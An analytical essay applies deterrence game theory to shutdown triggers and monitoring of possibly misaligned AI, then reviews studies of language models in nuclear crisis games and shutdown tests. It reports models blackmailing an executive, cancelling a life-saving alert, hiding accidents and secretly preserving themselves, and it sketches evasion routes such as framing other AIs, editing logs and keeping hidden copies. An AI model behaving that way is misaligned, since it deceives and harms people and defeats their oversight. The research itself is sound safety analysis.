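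Who does the monitoring matters too. Mohseni considers a population of AIs in which misaligned variants keep resources that aligned ones would leave to humans, and so spread faster unless monitors catch and penalise them. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, monitoring weakens as misaligned variants spread. Suppose aligned variants leave 30% of resources to humans, and monitors would catch 60% of misaligned variants and take all their resources if every monitor were aligned. Misaligned variants then die out if they start below half the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni's model has no false alarms. Adding them would let misaligned variants take over from a smaller starting share, because aligned variants would lose resources too.

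### If deterrence works, every alarm is false

If the threat of shutdown works perfectly, the AI never misbehaves and every alarm is false. By Bayes' rule, people should then give alarms no weight, since they would lose the AI's work by shutting it down, without preventing any misbehavior. But an AI that expects people to ignore alarms has no reason to behave. If it starts to misbehave, alarms become worth acting on and the threat is credible again.

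Mathematicians study this circularity in inspection games, in which an inspector tries to deter someone from breaking a rule. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with public transport in Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that ticket inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Checking every passenger would stop fare-dodging, but the inspectors would then collect no fines. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50. In equilibrium, inspectors check 5% of passengers, so the average fine for dodging equals the fare, and 2.5% of passengers dodge, so the fines just cover the cost of checking. If fewer people dodged, the inspectors would do better not to check anyone.

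Avenhaus then adds false alarms, in a model of a state that has signed an arms-control treaty. Perfect compliance is again not an equilibrium. The result carries over to an AI, with F and M again standing for the losses from a needless shutdown and an ignored threat. In equilibrium, the odds that the AI misbehaves at any given opportunity are

(f/q) × (F/M).

The AI misbehaves just often enough to make alarms worth acting on. If M is 100 times F, it misbehaves about once in 6,000 opportunities under the cautious trigger and once in 240 under the jumpy one. With one opportunity a month, that is once every 500 years under the cautious trigger and once every 20 under the jumpy one. The jumpy trigger produces more misbehaviour because it raises more false alarms, so misbehaviour has to be more frequent before alarms are worth acting on. With L = 100 and G = 30, people would act on only about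 half of the alarms from either trigger, which is just enough to make the AI indifferent between misbehaving and behaving.

Occasional cheating, which a tram operator can tolerate, is unacceptable when it means a takeover. But the AI that people are trying to deter need not be the one that cheats. Baliga and colleagues assume that attackers differ in how much they gain from an attack and that the defender cannot see these differences. If people believe that some AIs are undeterrable, and that these would attempt a takeover in more than one in 6,000 opportunities, they have reason to act on every alarm from the cautious trigger. Suspicion of a few undeterrable AIs may therefore keep the shutdown threat credible to the others.

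An inspector can also avoid the problem by committing to a rule in advance. In a second version of the treaty game, Avenhaus has the inspector always inspect and credibly announce a false-alarm rate. The inspector's best choice is the lowest rate at which the state gains nothing by cheating, and the state then complies. An AI company could do the same by publishing the least sensitive trigger that satisfies the (q − f)L condition and promising to act on every alarm. The main difficulty would be keeping that promise after a year in which every alarm had been false.

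Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, explain why someone might keep such a promise. They model a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, and the price falls if a firm cheats or if demand is weak. The firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

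In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so every price war punishes firms that everyone knows are innocent. The firms still fight these price wars because only the threat of one keeps each firm from cheating. In an illustration close to estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s, the trigger has a 2.5% chance of firing in any normal week and each price war lasts ten weeks, so an undeserved price war starts about once a year.

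A company could treat shutdowns in the same way, as necessary for keeping later AIs honest. But the cartel's punishments are easier to sustain for two reasons. Once a price war has begun, no firm gains by leaving it while the others keep competing, whereas people who have shut down a useful AI gain by restarting it and have to resist doing so. The cartel's punishments are also temporary, so the firms that suffer from them later benefit from renewed cooperation. A deleted AI gets no such benefit, and its deletion can deter only other AIs that learn of it and expect the same treatment.

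Green and Porter add that the most profitable cartel produces more than a monopolist would. By giving up some profit in normal times, the firms make cheating less tempting and need fewer and shorter price wars. An AI company could similarly reduce G, for example by keeping the AI away from systems it could use to escape. With G = 10 instead of 30, a trigger would need a gap of only 0.10 at L = 100, and could be much less sensitive.

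### When better detection weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues show that whether a better detector helps depends on which kind of error it removes. Besides false alarms and missed attacks, they consider misidentification, in which the defender blames the wrong party. In 1998, for example, the US Department of Defense traced break-ins on military computers to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq and sent a strike team. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

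Reducing false alarms always helps deterrence in the model. It widens the gap between q and f, and it makes each remaining alarm more believable, so the defender is more willing to act on it. Catching more attacks also helps, if the defender remains just as good at identifying who was responsible. But two other improvements can weaken deterrence.

Baliga and colleagues give an example in which the United States tries to deter North Korea and retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that an attack took place. North Korea's gain from an attack is a third of the harm it would suffer from retaliation. An alarm follows 75% of attacks and also sounds in 25% of periods without an attack. In equilibrium, North Korea takes 25% of its opportunities to attack, and the United States retaliates after two thirds of alarms.

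American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it in a quarter of attacks. They always retaliate when they find it, but these cases are too rare to deter attacks on their own. When an alarm comes without the snippet, the analysts become more inclined to dismiss it, because a real attack might well have contained the snippet. The rate of retaliation after these weaker alarms falls from two thirds to one third. As a result, North Korea attacks at 33% of its opportunities instead of 25%, even though the analysts have strictly better information than before.

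The same could happen to a company that discovered that some escape attempts leave a particular log entry. Engineers would soon treat any alarm without the entry as false, and an AI that knew this would have more reason to try to escape. The company could avoid the problem by committing to respond to alarms without the entry as often as before, but that would mean ignoring what its engineers had learned.

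Detection can also improve at the expense of identification. In the other example, Iran faces attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure who is responsible. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but any attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then improves its sensors so that it catches every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer be 75% sure that an apparently Saudi attack is Saudi, so it stops retaliating for those attacks, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. That makes Iran less sure about apparently Israeli attacks too, because a few of those are Saudi. In the end Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack whenever they can.

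A company that runs several AIs on the same servers could make this mistake by installing a monitor that records every large transfer but not which system ordered it. Each AI could then hide behind the others, especially if one of them was already known for misbehaving. Baliga and colleagues also find that attackers prefer to imitate an aggressive rival, so an AI with a bad record would be the best to frame. The company should give each system separate credentials before it buys a more sensitive monitor.

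### Automatic shutdown and threats left to chance

The paradox of success arises because people decide what to do after the alarm, when carrying out the threat no longer benefits them. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, illustrates the problem with a fictional chemist who carries a bomb that could kill him and anyone who tried to arrest him. The bomb protects him only if the police believe he would use it. A company can make its threat more credible to the AI by connecting the trigger directly to the power supply, so that shutdown does not depend on anyone believing the alarm.

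The drawback of automating the trigger is that every false alarm causes a shutdown. With one decision a month, the less sensitive version would shut down a well-behaved AI about once in eight years, and the more sensitive one every two or three months. Automation would also remove the kind of human check that ended the American nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980. How much credibility automation adds depends on whether the AI believes that nobody can override the trigger.

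In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling examines a less drastic method, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A threat to create a risk of disaster may be believed even when a threat of certain disaster would not be. A shutdown trigger could use this method by adding a lottery, so that an alarm leads to a shutdown with probability r. The condition then becomes r(q − f)L ≥ G. With the cautious trigger, L = 100 and G = 30, r only has to be 51%, so the lottery would prevent almost half of the needless shutdowns without encouraging the AI to misbehave. A machine would have to run the lottery, because people would be tempted to ignore results they disliked.

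Not every alarm needs an automated response. When the defender in Baliga and colleagues' model can commit to a policy in advance, every attacker attacks less often or equally often. Under the best policy, the defender retaliates more after some signals and possibly less after ambiguous ones. Their article *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) accordingly advises the United States to retaliate aggressively when it is clear who attacked and hold back when it isn't. A company could likewise automate the response to unmistakable acts, such as an AI cutting the wires to its off-switch, and let people decide how to respond to an unexplained data transfer.

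An AI might automate its threat by arranging for hidden copies to do damage if it stopped sending them a regular signal. But a power cut would then trigger the damage just as an attack would. The arrangement could deter people only if they knew about it, and once they knew, they would have a strong reason to hunt down the copies.

### Softer responses

A company could also make mistakes less harmful. The table compares four responses to an alarm, assuming that the AI loses 100 if it is deleted and 20 if it is reversibly paused. "Penalty" is the extra loss an AI should expect from misbehaving, which must be at least 30 to deter an AI with G = 30. "Cost of behaving" is what a well-behaved AI loses on average through false alarms. The last row assumes that investigators always reach the right answer.

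| Response to an alarm | Cautious: penalty | Cautious: cost of behaving | Jumpy: penalty | Jumpy: cost of behaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 59 | 1 | 55 | 40 |
| Delete if two independent detectors agree | 36 | 0.01 | 74 | 16 |
| Pause, then restart | 11.8 | 0.2 | 11 | 8 |
| Pause, then delete if investigators prove misbehaviour | 59.8 | 0.2 | 87 | 8 |

Requiring a second detector to confirm each alarm makes the jumpy trigger a stronger deterrent but weakens the cautious one, which then misses 64% of attempts instead of 40%. The cautious trigger still deters, and needless deletions become a hundred times rarer. The improvement is smaller if the detectors share causes of error, as they easily might.

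Delay works in a similar way. Suppose the company waits an hour before acting on an alarm from the cautious trigger, and in that time engineers explain nine out of ten false alarms. If the AI completes a third of the detected attempts within the hour and gets out of reach, q falls to 0.40 and f to 0.001. The penalty is 39.9, which is still enough. If it completes half of them, the penalty is 29.9 and the threat fails. People therefore need a good estimate of how quickly an AI could get beyond their control to decide how long they can wait.

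Staged restriction matches the response to the strength of the evidence. The jumpy trigger's alarms could be split into strong and weak ones. Strong alarms would follow 40% of misbehaviour and 0.5% of good behaviour, and lead to deletion. Weak alarms would follow 55% of misbehaviour and 39.5% of good behaviour, and only cut the AI's network access, which it counts as a loss of 10. Misbehaving would then raise the AI's average loss by about 41, enough to deter it, while a well-behaved AI would lose about 4.5 on average instead of 40.

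But a mild option can tempt people to use it too often. Baliga and colleagues find that, in their model, giving a defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, while adding a less destructive one can weaken it, because the defender may use it in cases that would previously have led to full retaliation. If the company's managers responded to half of the strong alarms by only cutting network access, the penalty would fall from 41 to 23, and an AI with G = 30 would misbehave. A staged system therefore needs a firm rule for when to move up a stage.

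A direct channel for explanations could clear up many alarms before anyone had to choose a stage, but a misaligned AI would offer the same innocent explanation as an aligned one. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows that even cheap talk between hostile states can change what each believes about the other's intentions. In its model, a state that feels threatened can give in or fight, but it can also build up its arms, find new allies or strike first. Revealing hostility can therefore hurt the state that reveals it, which is a reason to take a threat seriously. By the same reasoning, people should believe an AI that admits it would resist retraining, because the admission invites a shutdown. A reassuring message carries no such risk, so people would need something they could check, like the contractor's work order in the freight example.

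### When a reversible pause is worth its price

The mildest form of shutdown is to pause an AI and keep its files. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retirement and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. One reason for these commitments is that some Claude models had taken misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process.

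It is unclear how much such a promise would lower L. *Model weight preservation* describes it as a good precedent but suggests that storing weights probably achieves little directly. Anthropic has said only that it hopes to make old models available again. An AI that cared about its own survival might find storage reassuring, but one that wanted to finish a task would lose almost as much by being stored as by being deleted, especially if a successor with different goals took over the work.

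If a pause does reduce L from 100 to 20, it may be too mild to deter. The cautious trigger's penalty falls from 59 to 11.8, below a gain of 30. Even a perfect detector would raise the penalty only to 20, still below the gain.

The price may still be worth paying if a pause would undo the misbehaviour. So far the AI has kept its gain after a shutdown, like an AI whose copy has already escaped. If people can instead stop the transfer halfway, the AI gains only when nobody catches it, and the condition becomes

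(q − f)L ≥ (1 − q)G.

With a pause and G = 30, the cautious trigger narrowly fails this test (11.8 against 12), but the jumpy one passes easily (11 against 1.5). The AI behaves here mostly because it expects an attempt to fail, so a high catch rate matters more than a severe penalty. False alarms also do less damage, since each one only pauses the AI. A company that can interrupt an attempt in time should therefore combine a fairly sensitive trigger with a mild response.

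A pause is much harder to justify if it comes too late to undo the harm. With the cautious trigger, a threat of deletion would deter AIs with gains between 11.8 and 59, but a threat of a pause would not. Let b be the probability that such an AI gets an opportunity in a given month, and let F′ be people's loss from a needless pause. Replacing deletion with a pause reduces people's expected monthly loss by f(F − F′) but adds bM from attempts that deletion would have deterred. If F′ is a tenth of F and M is 100 times F, the pause is worthwhile only if b is below about 1 in 11,000, which nobody could establish with any confidence.

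This comparison assumes that people would carry out the deletion. If they are unwilling to delete a valuable AI over an alarm that is probably false, the threat of deletion was never credible, and replacing it with a pause loses no deterrence. The comparison also leaves out an AI's motive to strike first, which favours the pause. Under the jumpy trigger, a well-behaved AI loses 40 on average if alarms lead to deletion but only 8 if they lead to a pause.

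The policy in the last row of the table avoids most of the trade-off by pausing the AI to gain time and deleting it only if its guilt is proven. Avenhaus makes a similar assumption about arms inspections, in which a false alarm harms the inspected state less than a detected violation because inspectors can clear it up. With the cautious trigger, an AI with G = 30 behaves if investigators would prove its guilt in only about 38% of the real attempts that set off an alarm, provided that they never condemn an innocent AI. Investigating first also largely resolves the paradox of success, because people have little reason to delete an AI after an alarm that is probably false, but good reason to delete one that they know has tried to escape. The main weakness is that an AI that can edit its own logs could falsify the evidence to clear itself or incriminate another AI.

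A promise to preserve every model conflicts with this arrangement because it rules out deletion even for proven misbehaviour. A company could keep the promise and still treat guilty and innocent models differently by storing them all but restarting only the innocent ones. An AI that wanted to run again would then have something to lose by misbehaving, and the company could reverse a mistaken shutdown if new evidence cleared the AI years later.

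## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Game theory can show when an AI would gain by striking first, but not how a real one would interpret a threat or react to a warning. Researchers have begun to study this by having language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play national leaders in invented crises. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran an early study of this kind with five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. All five escalated, often unpredictably. They entered arms races, used nuclear weapons in rare cases, and sometimes cited the advantage of striking first to justify their choices.

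Those models are long out of date. A more elaborate experiment from February 2026 used newer models and added accidents, which makes it more useful for studying inadvertent escalation.

### A crisis game with accidents

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The two countries loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

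On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then publicly announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions. The models could not see the values Payne had assigned to these actions.

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
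| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear threats and demonstrations |
| 450 | A tactical (battlefield) nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 | A nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland |
| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | A threat to destroy major cities |
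| 950 | A final warning before an all-out attack |
| 1,000 | A nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

When a model chose an action of 125 or more, the simulation could replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. The appendices give the probability as 5%, 10% or 15% for a low, medium or high assessed risk of miscalculation. The side whose action was replaced learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the new action and had no way to tell that it was unintended.

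Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games (86%). The chance per move was small, but an average game contained about 13 nuclear-level moves. If each move has a 15% chance of causing an accident, 88% of games of that length will have at least one.

### Two all-out wars that nobody chose

Three games reached all-out nuclear war, which is 1,000 on the escalation scale. Gemini deliberately chose that level in one game. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725, and accidents raised both to 1,000.

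Payne's paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. The main text and several footnotes attribute the escalation to the accident rule, but four other footnotes state that GPT-5.2 chose it. The main text is more believable. In the game where GPT-5.2 chose 725, its written reasoning describes several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which fits that action and not an attack on cities. The jump from 725 to 1,000 is also exactly three steps, the most the accident rule allows.

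Payne takes these two cases as evidence that GPT-5.2's training left it with some restraint even when it was about to lose. That seems fair, but stopping at 950 is a weak form of restraint. Any accident at that level causes all-out war, so each turn spent there carries a 5% to 15% risk of war. A company that responds to alarms in stages faces a similar problem if a single mistake can turn its most severe reversible response into a deletion. It would be safer to require several separate steps between that response and deletion.

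### Why nobody admitted an accident

After an accident, a model could use its next public statement to explain that it had not meant to escalate. Payne's prompts suggested considering this, but no model gave such an explanation on any of the 46 turns with accidents.

Some models instead planned to exploit the confusion that accidents caused. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its opponent thought it more reckless than it was, and decided to use this to keep territory. GPT-5.2 saw a similar opportunity to look like a "madman", and Claude thought an accident could disguise a deliberate nuclear move. Payne quotes examples without counting them, so it is unclear how common such plans were.

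Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain others' actions by their character and overlook their circumstances. But the opponents may have reasoned soundly, because some players often did more than they had announced. Claude exceeded its announcements in 60% to 70% of its more aggressive moves. If a player had an accident on 10% of its turns and deliberately exceeded its announcement on 60% of the others, only 16% of the moves that went beyond its announcements would be accidents. If it deliberately exceeded its announcement on only 5% of the others, 69% would be accidents.

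The simulation also encouraged the harsher interpretation. For ten turns or more, it reminded players of an opponent's large nuclear escalations under the label "significant past deceptions", and Payne's description mentions no exception for accidents.

Humans and an AI would therefore find it easier to believe each other's claims of error if both had a record of doing what they said they would. They would still have to make those claims, so a direct line between the manager and the AI in the freight example would not have helped if neither had used it to explain itself. Payne did not test whether models would report accidents if their instructions required it, or whether opponents would believe them.

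### Threats that failed, and rules that rewarded escalation

Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. Payne reports a lower rate for actions at 450 or above, but gives it as 18% in one place and 14% (4 of 28) in another.

These numbers do not show how well the nuclear threats worked, because Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated after milder actions. If opponents would have backed down 10% of the time anyway, the threats made de-escalation more likely, but if they would have done so 30% of the time, the threats made it less likely.

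No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their original positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The game's rules are a simpler explanation. The side that acted more aggressively generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a concession usually meant losing territory. Several scenarios also included warnings that a country that backed down would lose its allies or its government. A side that launched an all-out nuclear attack alone lost some of its forces but could still win on territory. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn, so neither side faced the certain retaliation that Cold War deterrence relied on.

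Payne likens the game to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and false alarms change little in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how models interpret accidents than about whether an accident could start a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split in wins this favourable to the deadline games would occur about 3% of the time. This suggests that deadlines mattered, but the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. The result may be relevant to human–AI deterrence because an AI that knew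 when its owner planned to replace it would also face a deadline.

### Whether the model or the game causes the escalation

The closest thing to a replication suggests that the goals players receive matter a great deal. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. They avoided war, even when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

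League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They say they cannot tell whether their results differ from Payne's because of the goals or because players could invent moves. But players could invent moves in all three versions of their game, so the new goal is the more likely reason for the change between versions.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the models' training instead. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than ending a crisis or accepting defeat. Both explanations could be partly right. But League and Dawson's models had presumably learned from much the same literature and still avoided war twice, so training alone does not seem to explain the escalation.

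The list of options may also affect whether models use nuclear weapons. *To Nuke or Not to Nuke* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a scripted game can make nuclear weapons an obvious choice by including them on a short menu. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models with students in four political simulations. None of the models used nuclear weapons, but the simulations didn't offer that option.

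Chen and colleagues used the computer game Civilization V instead of a short menu, so permission to use nuclear weapons was one setting among dozens. The setting runs from 0, which forbids their use, to 100, which allows it whenever the tactical conditions are met. Thirteen models, including newer ones such as DeepSeek-V4, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, replayed 130 tense moments at which an AI player had raised this setting or put it at 80 or more. With the original prompt, the setting rose by between 0.4 and 7.4 points on average, depending on the model.

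Asking the models to consider the ethical impact of nuclear weapons lowered the setting by an average of 9.5 points. Deleting the previous player's written reasons for its decisions lowered it by 7.1, and doing both lowered it further. No combination prevented escalation every time. The effect of the written reasons matters for false alarms because an AI that records a suspicion in its notes could keep acting on it after the evidence has disappeared. Operators who clear up a false alarm may also need to correct the notes.

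Changes in wording had also reduced escalation in an older game. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) rebuilt Rivera and colleagues' simulation with a small model, Mistral-7B. According to Chen and colleagues, escalation fell substantially when a prompt asked for private thoughts about how to de-escalate.

### The same question, five times

Twenty-one games are too few to show how consistently a model behaves. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected far more data by using single multiple-choice questions instead of games. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560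 answers.

About half the scenarios concerned escalation. In these, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. The Chinese model ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM, also Chinese, chose one most often, in 23%. Nearly all of these nuclear recommendations were threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 1.9% of its answers.

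This looks very different from Payne's games, 95% of which included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Part of the difference is that each game involved many decisions, about 31 on average, counting both sides. If each decision had a 1.9% chance of leading to nuclear use, 45% of games would include it. The goals, the deadlines and the opponents' moves could account for the rest.

The models were also inconsistent. On average, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear answers. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

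Because these models are so inconsistent, running each staged crisis only once reveals little about how they behave. If an AI would launch a preemptive strike in 2% of runs, its operators would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a strike at least once.

The country a model advised affected its answers more than alarming language did. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate for only three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of the differences between countries may reflect real policies, since some states threaten to use nuclear weapons early. They also have no human answers to compare with the models'.

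An informal test suggests that some newer models are sensitive to nationality too. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, when the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none of 32 when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. If such differences carry over to other decisions, an AI's response to a warning of attack could depend on which country it thinks is attacking.

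### When the warning is false

The most direct test of a false warning used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. In *AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis summarised on the Effective Altruism Forum, Tao gave the models five crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. In some runs, the models also received advice from a supposed AI system, which was roughly right in the first four crises. In the fifth, the indicators suggested little danger, but the system reported a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

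Without the adviser, neither model launched an attack in the fifth crisis. With it, GPT-3.5 attacked in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. In five of its nine attacks, GPT-3.5 did not mention the adviser among its reasons and wrote that the indicators themselves looked dangerous. Someone reviewing those explanations would have overlooked the adviser's role.

Tao also estimated how likely an enemy attack had to seem before each model struck first. The threshold was about 54% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for GPT-4. Under the rule that one should act when P > F/(F + M), a 54% threshold implies that a needless nuclear strike (F) is only about 1.2 times as bad as failing to act on a real warning (M). The samples were tiny, and Tao did not test whether the same advice from a human would have been just as persuasive.

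For newer models, the closest test is one of Payne's scenarios. Before either side had made a move, both received a briefing that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Each warning was therefore false at the start, although it could soon come true.

The models reacted very differently. In one of these games, Gemini launched its all-out attack on the fourth turn, after its opponent announced a "final nuclear warning" three times in a row. Claude noted that its background file described the intelligence as only moderately reliable, with significant gaps. It first returned its forces to their original positions, and later considered that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack. Like the officers at NORAD, it checked one source against another, and it then escalated gradually and won.

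The briefing also stated that failing to strike first meant certain destruction, so Gemini may have attacked because it accepted the game's premise rather than because it judged warnings poorly. A better test would give models evidence of varying quality, leave out the instruction to strike first, and include real attacks so that it could measure missed warnings as well as false alarms.

### Playing a leader with nothing to lose

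Panda and Reddie object that games between language models produce data about language models, not about how human leaders would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is less of a problem for human–AI deterrence, which depends partly on how the AI behaves. But no human took part in Payne's games, so they don't show how people would behave towards an AI. The two sides also thought at similar speeds, and neither could switch the other off.

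The models were also playing characters. Payne described one leader as cautious and the other as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and Gemini repeated parts of the second description when explaining its strategy. The differences between models persisted even though each model played both leaders, so the characters do not fully explain the models' behavior. The models may also have behaved more recklessly because the crises were simulated. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling models that Civilization V was not a game and that their actions had real effects. On average, this did not reduce escalation, though the models may still have treated it as a game.

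Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that such games can expose failures but cannot show that a model is safe. A model that hides an accident in a game shows it can reason that way, but one that behaves well may just have had no reason to misbehave. A model that lost one of these games gave up only imaginary territory and kept running. An AI facing deletion might have more at stake, and researchers have tested this situation by telling models that they are about to be shut down.

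## Tests in which AI models face shutdown or replacement

In the best-known of these tests, a language model works as an email assistant called Alex in a fictional office. It learns from its inbox that an executive, Kyle, will shut it down at five o'clock and that he is having an affair. Anthropic built the scenario for *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 study that counted how often models used the affair to blackmail him.

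The study covered 16 models. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives the blackmail rates for five of them: 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme version, the models faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's agenda. Most of them were willing to cancel an emergency alert that would have saved his life.

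Anthropic deliberately gave the models only two options, failing or doing harm, and said that real workplaces usually offer others. Having another option seems to make blackmail much less likely. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an experiment with ten models in which blackmail fell from 38.73% to 1.21% when the models could escalate their concerns through a channel under outside control.

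### What drives the blackmail

The scenario puts several pressures on the model at once, and the remedy depends on which of them causes the blackmail. A promise that a successor will finish the work might reassure an AI that only wants the work done, but not one that wants to survive.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, reran the scenario with Qwen3.6-27B and gave it no goal. It still blackmailed Kyle in 121 of 240 runs, so an assigned goal was not necessary. They then tested four goals on a version of the model that they had trained to accept facts stated in its prompt. That version blackmailed in 11 of 60 runs without a goal and in 23 of 60 when told to put practical results above ethical concerns. The other three goals, such as developing AI safely or deploying it quickly, did not raise the rate. The instruction to put results above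 ethics apparently mattered more than having a goal to protect. The model faced shutdown in every run, so the experiment cannot show how much of the blackmail that threat caused.

In the 2025 study, models blackmailed more often when their written reasoning treated the scenario as real than when it treated it as a test. Sutradhar and Roger found no clear effect from telling a model that the setting was real. The model blackmailed in 8, 13 or 20 of 120 runs, depending on where in the prompt the statement appeared, and in 13 of 120 without it. These results are compatible because the model in the later experiment rarely mentioned a test to begin with, so there was little suspicion for the statement to remove.

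*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. The original 0% rate therefore seems to have depended partly on the model recognising the test.

In all these runs, the model received a correct warning, because the story ended in a shutdown. The results show that some models will act against people to prevent a shutdown they know is coming. They do not show how strong the evidence must be before a model acts, which is what matters in a false alarm. In the freight example, the AI's only evidence was a loss of access and some late-night logins.

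### Newer models and the old test

Claude models no longer fail the original test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 0% failure rate on Anthropic's tests of this kind, and heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports perfect scores for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the earlier failures to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When Claude 4 models had to act on their own with software tools, they fell back on patterns from their earliest training text. They continued the prompt as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, in the way such stories about AI often go. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

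Examples of good behaviour did not help much on their own. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined similar temptations lowered the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests from 22% to 15%. When the AI also explained its ethical reasons in the transcripts, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a far smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma, worked about as well.

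The last result is the most encouraging, because those conversations did not resemble the test. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled it. The model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A company that trains a model to pass a shutdown test may therefore lose a useful warning without making the model much safer.

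Models from other companies have also misbehaved in newer scenarios. Lynch and colleagues describe a staged shutdown in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to comply gracefully but secretly acted to preserve itself. This example is a single transcript from a search designed to find failures, so it shows that the behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

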